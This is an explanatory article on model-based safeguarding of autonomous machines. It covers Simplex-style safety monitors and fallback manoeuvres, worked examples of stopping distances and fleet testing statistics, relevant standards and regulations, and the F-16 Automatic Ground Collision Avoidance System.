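# Model-based safeguarding of autonomous systems: how it works, why it is spreading and where it fails

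## What is model-based safeguarding?

Model-based safeguarding is a way of keeping autonomous machines safe while they work. A driverless car, a drone or a warehouse robot carries an explicit model of itself and its surroundings, uses it to predict whether the next action could lead to harm, and blocks or replaces the action if it could. Engineers in several fields developed the idea independently, so it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists active safety, safety filtering, emergency braking and sandboxing among them.

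An autonomous system is a technical system that pursues its goals without outside intervention in conditions that nobody fully knows in advance. A conveyor belt also runs without intervention, but its designers know what conditions it will meet. In *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, a review of 40 approaches from vehicles, industry and medicine, Müller, Jung and colleagues treat the ability to cope with unpredictable surroundings as the core difference between an autonomous system and a merely automated one. For them, safeguarding means keeping an autonomous system out of critical states, detecting a critical state if one occurs, and recovering from it automatically.

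Engineering standards treat a system as safe when designers have reduced its risk to a tolerable level. Risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. A robot that does ten euros' worth of damage once in a thousand trips therefore carries the same risk as one that does a thousand euros' worth once in a hundred thousand. In practice, few systems calculate this product directly. Of the vehicle approaches in the review, 55% used distance to obstacles as their measure. Müller and colleagues explain that designers often assign every collision the same high severity, so they only need to estimate its likelihood, and they use distance as a proxy for that.

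### What the model contains

A safeguarding model has four parts, which describe how the system moves, what surrounds it, how people and other machines may behave, and what counts as harm.

The ground-robot model in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) is simple enough to show all four. It describes the robot's own motion by its position, direction and speed, its maximum acceleration, its minimum braking power and the longest possible delay between control decisions. It represents the surroundings as a set of points, each the nearest edge of an obstacle. It assumes almost nothing about how others behave. An obstacle may move in any direction at any moment, but never faster than a known top speed. This is enough to calculate the obstacle's reachable set, which is every place it could get to within a given time.

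Specifying the harm to prevent is harder than it sounds. "No collisions" is a reasonable requirement if everything except the robot stands still. Once other things move, no robot can guarantee it, because a forklift can always run into a parked machine. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker property, passive safety, under which the robot never hits anything while it is itself moving. A robot could satisfy this property and still stop abruptly in front of a cyclist. Their stricter version also requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake, which means knowing how hard they can brake and how quickly they react.

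### Models for design and models for operation

Safety engineers were using models to analyse machines long before machines carried models of their own. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a robot failing to stop, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The brake might fail, or the distance sensor and the bumper switch might fail together. If engineers know the probability of each failure, they can use the tree to calculate the probability of the event. Model-based safety analysis does the same with a more detailed description of the system. In the modelling language AltaRica, an engineer describes a pump as standing by, working or failed, and states how often it moves from one condition to another. Software then finds the sequences of events that would make the whole plant fail. Engineers used one version of AltaRica in certifying the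 flight controls of the Falcon 7X business jet.

The results of such an analysis usually go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After that, the model is no longer needed, because the aircraft does not use it in flight.

Model-based safeguarding concerns models that the system consults while it is running. A fault tree can estimate how often a robot's brakes will fail over ten years, but it cannot determine whether a robot moving at 2 m/s with a shelf 1.9 m ahead may continue for another fifth of a second. That decision requires a model that takes in current measurements and returns an answer within that fifth of a second.

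The two kinds of assessment differ in when the system uses the model, not in when the calculations are done. For example, designers can work out in advance which combinations of speed and distance are safe and store the result for the robot to look up as it drives. Mitsch and colleagues turn their design-time proofs into checks that the robot runs during operation. Designers increasingly want both kinds of assessment because nobody can list in advance every situation an autonomous system will meet.

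### The Simplex architecture

Most systems of this kind are based on the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts its development 20 years earlier, in the 1990s. The architecture has three components and a rule for switching between two of them.

The main controller does the task. It may be a neural network, a complicated planning program or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove anything about it. The fallback manoeuvre is a simple action, prepared in advance, that brings the system to a safe condition, such as a robot braking or an aircraft levelling its wings and pulling up. The safety monitor sits between the main controller and the motors and selects whether the motors receive the controller's commands or the fallback manoeuvre. If the monitor can also alter commands, engineers usually call the whole device a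 safety filter.

The fallback, unlike the main controller, does not need to be good at the job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's fallback can be to brake, even though braking will never deliver a parcel. This lower requirement makes the fallback simple enough to verify when the main controller is not.

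The switching rule is the hard part because it has to intervene while a collision can still be avoided. Checking only that the proposed command leads to a safe next state is not enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that vehicles have inertia, so by the time the next state is a collision, it is too late to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could keep from crashing.

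So the monitor needs a stricter test, based on the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can still avoid harm indefinitely, according to the model. In a Simplex design, these are normally the states from which the fallback manoeuvre works. In every control cycle, the monitor uses the model to calculate the state to which the main controller's proposed command would lead. It lets the command through if that state is in the safe set and otherwise sends the fallback command.

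If the system starts in the safe set, it stays there, because every cycle ends with the system still in the set. When the monitor passes a command, that command leads to another state in the set. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state in which the fallback works, and keeps the system in the set. This proof doesn't depend on how the main controller reaches its decisions, so the controller's developers can retrain it every week without redoing the proof.

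In practice, monitors act a little early because they measure the state only at intervals, and it can change between measurements. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common approach of shrinking the safe set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each interval lasts.

A second rule must set when the main controller regains control. The monitor could return control as soon as the danger has passed, but then the system may switch rapidly between the main controller and the fallback, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers. Alternatively, the monitor can keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition. The automatic system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives works this way, and releases control once the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

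Simplex shifts the need for trust from the main controller to the monitor and the fallback, which must both be correct and keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if both execute in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them voids it. Mehmood and colleagues show that the fallback, like the main controller, need not be verified in advance. In their variant, an unverified program proposes a complete escape plan at each step, and the monitor checks the plan against the model before accepting it. If the plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In simulation, this kept 15 F-16s at least 1,500 feet apart as they all crossed the same circle, although the neural networks steering them would have caused a collision on their own. However, safety in this variant depends almost entirely on the monitor and its model.

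Judging every situation by the fallback can also reduce performance, because the monitor will sometimes intervene unnecessarily, which engineers call a nuisance activation. Suppose a robot is about to steer safely around a box, but braking is the only fallback in the model. The monitor will intervene before the robot gets too close to stop, even though the turn would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a common source of excess caution in filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre.

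Model-based safeguarding is not always worthwhile, because it adds parts that can fail and software that needs testing. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, and they do not think it justifies using a main controller that nobody trusts.

### A delivery robot on a wet floor

A numerical example shows what the monitor calculates and how it can go wrong. A delivery robot drives down a corridor at speed v towards a stationary box. Its sensors and computer need a reaction time t before the brakes engage, and the brakes then slow it at a steady rate b. The monitor has to calculate how much room the robot needs to stop.

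During the reaction time the robot keeps its speed and covers a distance of v·t. Braking to a halt then takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The gap it needs is therefore

v·t + v²/(2b).

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.4 m before it starts to brake and 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. The monitor lets the main controller drive freely while the gap ahead is larger than this stopping distance, and brakes when the gap is about to fall below it.

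If someone then mops the floor, the wet surface halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s². The reaction distance stays at 0.4 m, but the braking distance doubles to 2.0 m, so the robot now needs 2.4 m to stop. A monitor that still uses the old figure will allow full speed until the robot is 1.4 m from the box, even though the robot can no longer stop in time once it is closer than 2.4 m. When the monitor intervenes at 1.4 m, the robot hits the box at about 1.4 m/s, or 70% of its original speed.

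The sensors in this story measured the gap correctly, the monitor did its arithmetic correctly and the brakes came on when they should. The fault lies in one number, which described a dry floor. Any such difference between the model and the behaviour of the real system or its surroundings is called a model mismatch.

Besides the braking figure, the formula assumes that the robot holds a steady speed while it reacts and that the box stays still. Mitsch and colleagues derive longer versions that drop these assumptions. For the same robot, those versions give the following gaps.

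| What the model assumes | Gap needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| Dry floor, steady speed, stationary obstacle | 1.4 m |
| As above, but the robot may be accelerating at 1 m/s² while it reacts | 1.63 m |
| As in the first row, but a wet floor halves the braking | 2.4 m |
| As in the first row, but a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 2.6 m |

Each row is correct only under its assumptions, as is every guarantee in this field: if the robot brakes at least this hard, reacts at least this fast and meets nothing moving faster than this, it will not collide. Mitsch and colleagues checked their versions with a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, and the results cover all possible values of speed, braking and delay. That is much stronger evidence about the model than any number of test drives could supply. But a proof can only show that a model contains no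 errors of logic, they write, and "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a significant deviation between the real system and its model makes the guarantee invalid, which is why someone has to measure the real robot's brakes.

The robot's operator could restrict it to dry floors. This would narrow its operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and the guarantee would then depend on the cleaning staff keeping the floors dry. Alternatively, the operator could permanently set the braking figure in the model to the wet-floor value of 1 m/s². The robot would then need an extra metre of clearance even on dry floors, or have to slow down to about 1.5 m/s to keep the old gap. But 1 m/s² is only a guess at the worst case. If spilt oil cuts the braking to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs a gap of 4.4 m.

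## Why check safety during operation as well as before release?

The delivery robot hit the box because its monitor was still using a braking figure for dry floors. Its designers could have tested it on wet floors before they sold it, but they would also have needed to test oily floors, worn tyres, heavy parcels and ramps. At some point they would have had to release it without testing every condition.

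Engineers check safety during operation because no test programme can cover every situation, learned controllers are hard to inspect, fatal events are rare, and software changes after testing ends. An onboard monitor checks each action in real time, and the manufacturer collects data from machines in service to find out whether the original safety case still holds.

### Too many situations

Suppose ten conditions affect whether the robot can stop in time, such as floor grip, load, slope and tyre wear, and each can take five values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations. The designers would need a little under 19 years to test them all, running one test a minute, day and night. With two more conditions that each take five values, they would need more than 460 years.

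Engineers call this growth state space explosion, and Müller and colleagues say it is why designers are assessing safety during operation as well as at the design stage. Exhaustive checking still works for small problems. One inspection drone in their review had so few safety constraints that its designers could cover all of them. The designers of an autonomous ferry worked from a fixed list of possible accidents and estimated the risks from current statistics. Their method does not cover accidents missing from the list, and the statistics may change.

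A monitor avoids most of the explosion in test cases because it only has to assess the current situation. The stopping-distance formula covers every combination of speed and gap. But oil and tyre wear enter the formula only through the braking figure, so someone still has to find out how low that figure can go. The designers have less to test, but they still have to test the model's assumptions.

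### Controllers that nobody can read

In traditional aviation certification, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test that code. This does not work for a neural network, because its code is a short routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for pedestrians".

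Researchers can prove some properties of learned controllers. Müller and colleagues describe a method that searches for a mathematical boundary between safe and unsafe states and then verifies it. However, the method's developers demonstrated it only on a problem with few variables.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, gives aircraft designers an architecture for run-time assurance, the aviation term for a monitor with a fallback. It presents this "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that are complex or unverified, including commercial off-the-shelf products whose makers did not follow aerospace processes. The alternative applies only to those functions, so engineers still have to verify the monitor and the fallback before the aircraft flies.

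### The arithmetic of rare events

Many people die on the roads, but deaths are rare per mile driven. The United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

Call the probability of getting through one mile without a fatal crash R. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the probability of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A car that was exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would therefore have a clean record after n miles with probability Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than the benchmark, the testers must drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5%, so that luck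 becomes an unlikely explanation. For a confidence level C,

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is −0.0000000109, which gives about 275 million miles. (For any rare event at 95% confidence, the answer is close to three divided by the failure rate.) A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

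A clean record of that length only shows that the cars are probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure the rate and to show an improvement. All the figures in the table assume 95% confidence, and those in the last row also assume an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
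|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances made pre-release testing look hopeless in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Today's larger fleets shorten the wait. If 3,000 cars each covered 50,000 miles a year, they would reach 275 million miles in under two years. But a fleet of that size is already a commercial service, so the proof would come after release. The rarity of crashes is therefore mainly a reason to collect data in service.

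Like any model, the formula can fail to match the world. It assumes that every mile carries the same risk, so 275 million miles in a sunny city would not show how the cars perform on ice.

The rarity of harm is also an indirect argument for an onboard monitor. Suppose the main controller gets into a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 miles, and the monitor fails to prevent harm in at most one in 10,000 of those situations. If these failures are independent, harm occurs at most once in 100 million miles. By the same formula, testers could support the first figure with about 30,000 miles free of dangerous situations, and the second with about 30,000 staged emergencies in which the monitor always worked. A company could finish both tests in months, whereas testing the combined figure directly looked impossible. However, independence is a large assumption. If both components rely on the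 same camera, a smear of mud can disable both at once.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run 30,000 emergencies overnight, which few companies would stage with real cars. It can also simulate a cyclist falling in front of the car in heavy rain ten thousand times, at slightly different speeds, without hurting anyone, and then repeat the same tests on the next version of the software. Kalra and Paddock list virtual testing among the methods that should supplement road tests, although they expect uncertainty to remain even when developers use all of them.

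More simulation cannot remove that uncertainty, because the simulator is a model too. If a car covers 275 million simulated miles without a death, the formula gives 95% confidence only about the death rate in the simulator. Simulating more miles makes the result more precise but no more realistic. For example, a robot simulated only on dry floors could run for a billion miles without showing how it would behave on wet ones. Müller and colleagues describe a robot training method that depends on a simulator conservative enough never to classify unsafe behaviour as safe. Checking that property requires comparing the simulator with real machines, for example by measuring how far they slide on different floors.

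This matters for much of the research in the field. Of the approaches in the Stuttgart review, 55% took their data mainly from simulation or a model, and 33% used historical real-world data.

### Updates weaken old evidence

Suppose a manufacturer completes its 275 million miles and then installs new software. The calculation is valid only if R is the same for every mile, and the new version may have a different R. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to conventional code affects only one function. But retraining a neural network can alter numbers throughout it, so they have much less reason to assume that the old record still applies. The 100-car fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month, so if its software changed monthly, no version would complete even 1% of the required distance.

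As in any Simplex design, the evidence for an unchanged monitor remains valid after these updates. But the hardware and surroundings also change, as when sensors wear out or new kinds of vehicle appear on the road. These changes can make the monitor's model inaccurate even if nobody touches its code, and data from service is the most direct way to detect this.

### What the Stuttgart review measured

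Müller and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart concluded that assessment in operation is an emerging trend and that model-based approaches are therefore gaining importance. They searched two databases of technical literature for work on safety and autonomy published between January 2016 and April 2020. They found 204 publications and analysed 40, leaving out those that contributed too little to their questions or repeated an approach already covered. As a result, their percentages describe the variety of approaches, not how many researchers or companies use each one.

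Of the approaches reviewed, 23% assume that the surroundings do not change at all. Another 47% assume that the surroundings change but keep the system's models fixed, and the remaining 30% have models that change too. Only nine approaches fundamentally update their models during operation, and all nine update only the map. (Nine is 30% of 30 papers, not of 40, so these shares evidently leave some papers out.) The review concludes that most approaches assume static surroundings, but by its own figures only 23% do, while 70% use models that do not change.

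The argument for safety rests on tests and collected evidence in 70% of the approaches, on the systematic way the system makes decisions in 32.5%, on mathematical proof in 17.5% and on safe design in 7.5%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some approaches use more than one argument. Müller and colleagues find the low share of proofs reasonable, since a proof has preconditions that are hard to guarantee in unpredictable surroundings. They also consider testing impractical as the main argument for systems that work in the open world, even though most of the approaches use it.

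The reviewers' statement about monitoring's growing importance is an informed judgement, since none of this evidence measures a trend. Their review pools four years of papers without counting them by year, and only nine of the 40 papers deal with monitoring, which the reviewers found surprisingly few.

Standards and regulations are better evidence that model-based safeguarding is spreading than paper counts or deployment figures, because they have dates and specify what a manufacturer must do. Papers on the method are hard to count by year because it has so many names, and a rise in one of them may only mean that researchers have changed their vocabulary. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites a forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035, but a count of vehicles does not show how many carry a separate safety model. The F-16's automatic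 recovery system is a clear case of the method in service, but a single case is not enough to establish a trend.

### What standards and rules require

Aviation has moved furthest towards accepting the architecture itself. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group with members from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, described the thinking behind ASTM's F3269 standard while it was being revised. Its title then covered only unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 edition dropped that restriction. That edition remains active and is included in ASTM's 2026 annual volume. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer that follows it still needs approval for its aircraft. In January 2025 ASTM began a guide on failures that arise when aircraft systems work together. According to ASTM's description of the draft (2025), no standard yet offers ways to monitor such failures, assess their risk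 and deal with them in flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats monitoring as an addition to work on the learned component. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the agency sets objectives for the training data and learning process, and accepts monitoring with a conventional backup as a way to handle the remaining risk. In November 2025, it published a first set of proposed specifications for consultation.

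Two voluntary standards shape practice in driverless vehicles. ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. It requires developers to look for such weaknesses both before release and in the field. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition dates from 2023, calls for a safety case and for measurements in service that show whether the case's assumptions still hold. Neither standard prescribes a Simplex design.

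European law comes closer to requiring one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It is in force, and the current text dates from March 2026. The vehicle must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid it. It must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including rain, snow, fog and poor light, and anticipate leaving them. It must also diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still drive. If it cannot, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, the legal term for a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. During this manoeuvre, the vehicle should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and if a fault has weakened the brakes, it must allow for the remaining braking capacity. A vehicle with a fixed braking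 figure, like the delivery robot's, could not meet that requirement.

Even so, the regulation specifies what the vehicle must do and leaves the manufacturer to decide how. A single large neural network could in principle satisfy it without containing an explicit model or a separate monitor.

The United Nations rules leave even more to the manufacturer's argument. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance after release. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chair of the drafting group says the rules rely on these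 elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An older UN rule for lane keeping, Regulation 157, is more prescriptive and includes models of how a competent driver would react.

The two texts have different legal effects. The first, Regulation No. 185, is one under which authorities approve types of vehicle. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. As of December 2026 it is therefore not in force, and it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each signatory, including the United States, is expected to start its own process for bringing some or all of it into national rules, according to NHTSA's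 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

China has published a mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person responsible for taking over does not respond, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself.

These rules support half of the Stuttgart conclusion. Since 2020, regulators in several large markets have made assessment during operation a legal requirement or adopted texts that will do so, but they have not required explicit models. Outside aviation, a manufacturer can meet most of these requirements by collecting data and building a vehicle that reacts well, regardless of its internal design.

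### Does checking in operation excuse weak design?

Critics can argue from the wording of F3269 that if run-time assurance is an alternative to design-time assurance, a company behind schedule has a reason to release a poor controller and rely on the monitor to limit the consequences. They can similarly object that regulations that rely on monitoring after release make the public part of the test.

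In the earlier calculation, the monitor fails in one dangerous situation out of 10,000. If the main controller causes such a situation once in 10,000 miles, harm occurs once in 100 million miles. If a careless developer lets the controller cause one every 100 miles, harm occurs once in a million miles, so the vehicle is a hundred times more dangerous even though the monitor is as good as before.

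Defenders of the approach reply that it adds to design work rather than replacing it. Müller and colleagues describe assessment in operation as a complement to assessment at the design stage. The UN's Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests as well as monitoring after release. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock argued for pilot studies and for rules that change as evidence comes in, because they thought it might be impossible to establish safety before release by any method.

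Monitoring can also expose poor design. The European Commission's regulation requires the vehicle to record every emergency operation and every minimal risk manoeuvre, together with the software version that was running. If an update makes the main controller worse, these counts should rise long before anyone can detect a change in the number of deaths. I would find this reply more convincing if the counts had consequences. Unless someone sets a limit, a company can record a thousand interventions and treat each one as a success.

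Monitoring during operation can replace testing before release only for the harms that the monitor's model includes. A stopping-distance check can justify less testing of how the delivery robot avoids boxes. If the robot works in a hospital, the same check won't prevent it from taking medicine to the wrong ward, because the check covers only the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles.

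## How does a model find the last safe moment to intervene?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. It happens to fighter pilots who lose their sense of which way is up, fix their attention on a target or faint under the acceleration of a hard turn. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to an Air Force report in DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012).

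Cockpit warnings did not solve the problem, because an unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond to them. Auto GCAS, which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014, therefore flies the escape itself. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller and an autopilot flies the fallback manoeuvre. The autopilot takes over completely, whereas engineers have tried a more gradual intervention on a test F-16.

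### One cycle of the calculation

Each cycle starts with an estimate of the aircraft's state. An open-source version for small aircraft, documented in the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, takes in 14 quantities, including position, height, bank angle, vertical speed, airspeed, weight, wind and air density. The monitor uses these to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. On the F-16, the recovery is a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.

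The monitor then compares the predicted path with a stored map of terrain heights. In the open-source version, the path is a string of points, each with an estimate of how far to the side the aircraft might be. The monitor draws a circle of that radius around each point, finds the highest ground inside it and adds a vertical margin to that height. The margin has to cover errors in the measured state, the predicted recovery and the map, as well as the height the aircraft loses while the computer is working.

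The pilot keeps control as long as the whole recovery path stays above the terrain by more than the margin. When part of the path touches the margin, the recovery is about to become impossible. If the monitor then confirms that the sensors are working and that the aircraft is not landing, the autopilot starts the recovery. The pilot can override the autopilot at any time, and gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

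The delivery robot's monitor applied the same rule with a stopping distance in place of a recovery path.

### Why the monitor predicts the recovery

A simpler monitor could extend the aircraft's present course and act when impact was, say, three seconds away. To see why this fails, suppose an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle γ towards flat ground. It needs a time t to roll upright and build up the pull. During that time it descends v·t·sin γ. It then follows a curve. Of the 5 g, roughly 1 g offsets gravity and 4 g bends the path upwards, so the curve has a radius of about v²/(4g), where g is 9.81 m/s². Levelling out takes a further v²/(4g) × (1 − cos γ) of height. The recovery therefore uses about

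v·t·sin γ + v²/(4g) × (1 − cos γ).

The table applies this to an aircraft flying at 250 m/s, or 900 km/h, with an illustrative t of 1.5 seconds.

| Dive angle | Height the recovery uses | Time to impact from that height if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 89 m | 2.1 s |
| 30° | 401 m | 3.2 s |
| 60° | 1,121 m | 5.2 s |

No single countdown suits all three dives. A monitor that always acted 3.2 seconds before impact would be just in time at 30°. At 60° it would start pulling up at about 690 m, far too low, and at 10° it would take control more than a second before it had to. An upside-down aircraft also needs longer to roll upright. If the roll takes one more second, the recovery from the 30° dive uses another 125 m of height. A monitor that predicts the recovery accounts for both the dive angle and the roll, and it can let pilots fly close to the ground as long as they can still recover.

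The prediction also depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. Certified civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A 2 g pull leaves only about 1 g to bend the path, so recovering from the 30° dive at 250 m/s would take more than 1,000 m of height. Small aircraft need less height because they fly much more slowly. At 50 m/s, the same dive and pull use about 72 m.

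Slow aircraft turn tightly but climb poorly, so versions of the system for these aircraft predict three recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor acts only when the last recovery that would still work is about to fail, and the autopilot then flies that one. Designers call this "last man standing". A monitor with only one recovery would intervene too early more often. For example, a pilot flying towards a ridge can keep control for longer if the model includes a turn away from it.

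### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked three requirements from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose, and this order determines what the system does when its information is doubtful. If the monitor cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because pulling up could steer the aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives two reasons for the second priority. Pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected, and an unexpected climb can distract or disorient a pilot.

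LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed, from erroneous activations, which result from a fault such as a serious error in the terrain map. An erroneous activation can create a danger where there was none. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose safety system caused accidents, as the reason for counting these harms.

LeClair and colleagues measure the system's overall effect with a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 ground collisions without the system. With it, 20 happen in conditions it does not cover, 2 happen because a recovery fails, and the system itself causes 3. The ratio is 25/100, or 0.25. Anything below 1 is an improvement, but they also want a separate limit on the collisions the system causes. They propose that faults should create a risk of collision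 at most once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route.

### How large should the margin be?

Before choosing a margin, the designers of Auto GCAS had to find out what pilots consider too early. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort and rated their anxiety at that moment. The rating showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. All the errors in the model have to fit within the nuisance budget, which is the interval between the moment when a pilot would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment when a recovery would clear the ground.

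An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the errors in the monitor's prediction of the lowest clearance during a recovery follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m. The monitor acts when the predicted clearance falls to the margin, so the aircraft hits the ground if the prediction was too high by more than the margin. Suppose also that the smallest predicted clearance in each normal low-level training dive averages 100 m, with a standard deviation of 30 m. The monitor will interrupt any dive in which the predicted clearance falls below the margin.

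| Margin | Real emergencies in which the recovery fails | Normal dives interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16% | 0.4% |
| 40 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60 m | 0.13% | 9% |
| 80 m | 0.003% | 25% |

Raising the margin from 40 m to 60 m prevents nearly all the remaining crashes but quadruples the interruptions. Adding another 20 m prevents very few further crashes and interrupts a quarter of all dives. If pilots respond by switching the system off, the larger margin protects them less than the smaller one.

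A more accurate model reduces both failures and interruptions of normal dives. If the designers halve the prediction error to 10 m, a 20 m margin fails 2.3% of the time, the same rate as the 40 m margin before, and interrupts only 0.4% of normal dives. This is why so much of the engineering goes into predicting the recovery accurately.

The acceptable margin also depends on who is flying. US Air Force flight testers treat a dive as routine if the crew has more than 8 seconds to react, and as high risk if it has less than 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery. For an unaware civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to intervene with 4 to 10 seconds left.

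### What the F-16 record shows

Flight tests before the system entered service showed that the recovery works on a real aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, with a final flight over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. DefenceTalk reports more than 2,000 recoveries, though the two may have counted different sets of flights. The tests are good evidence about the prediction and the autopilot, but weaker evidence about how often the system would help in ordinary service, because the dives were staged and the test pilots were alert.

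The main evidence from service is a count of saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives the manufacturer's figure of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the higher one may be newer. An earlier NASA count gave 10 pilots "and one more pending review", which indicates that someone examines a case before it is counted.

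Counting a save assumes that the pilot would have crashed without the system. The Air Force has no control group to test this, because only a simulator can repeat the same dive with the system switched off. Some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves, but with a 60 m margin and a descent of 125 m/s, a pilot who has not yet reacted has only about half a second left. The count is most convincing where other evidence shows that the pilot could not react. Lockheed Martin describes a student who fainted in a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder.

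The number of pilots saved is less certain than the number of aircraft saved, because some pilots might have ejected or survived the crash. Between 1992 and 2004, 34 accidents killed 24 people. At that rate, 12 accidents would have killed eight or nine people, not 13. A count of saves also omits nuisance activations, failed recoveries and any harm the system caused.

A fall in the accident rate would be stronger evidence. The 34 accidents came to about 2.6 a year, whereas FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had none in more than eight years after the Air Force installed the system. Even if better training had already cut the old rate to one a year, the chance of eight years without an accident would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000, assuming accidents occur independently. So luck is a poor explanation if the reported zero is right. To confirm the fall, someone would have to check the accident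 reports, identify which aircraft had a working system and compare the flight hours in the two periods.

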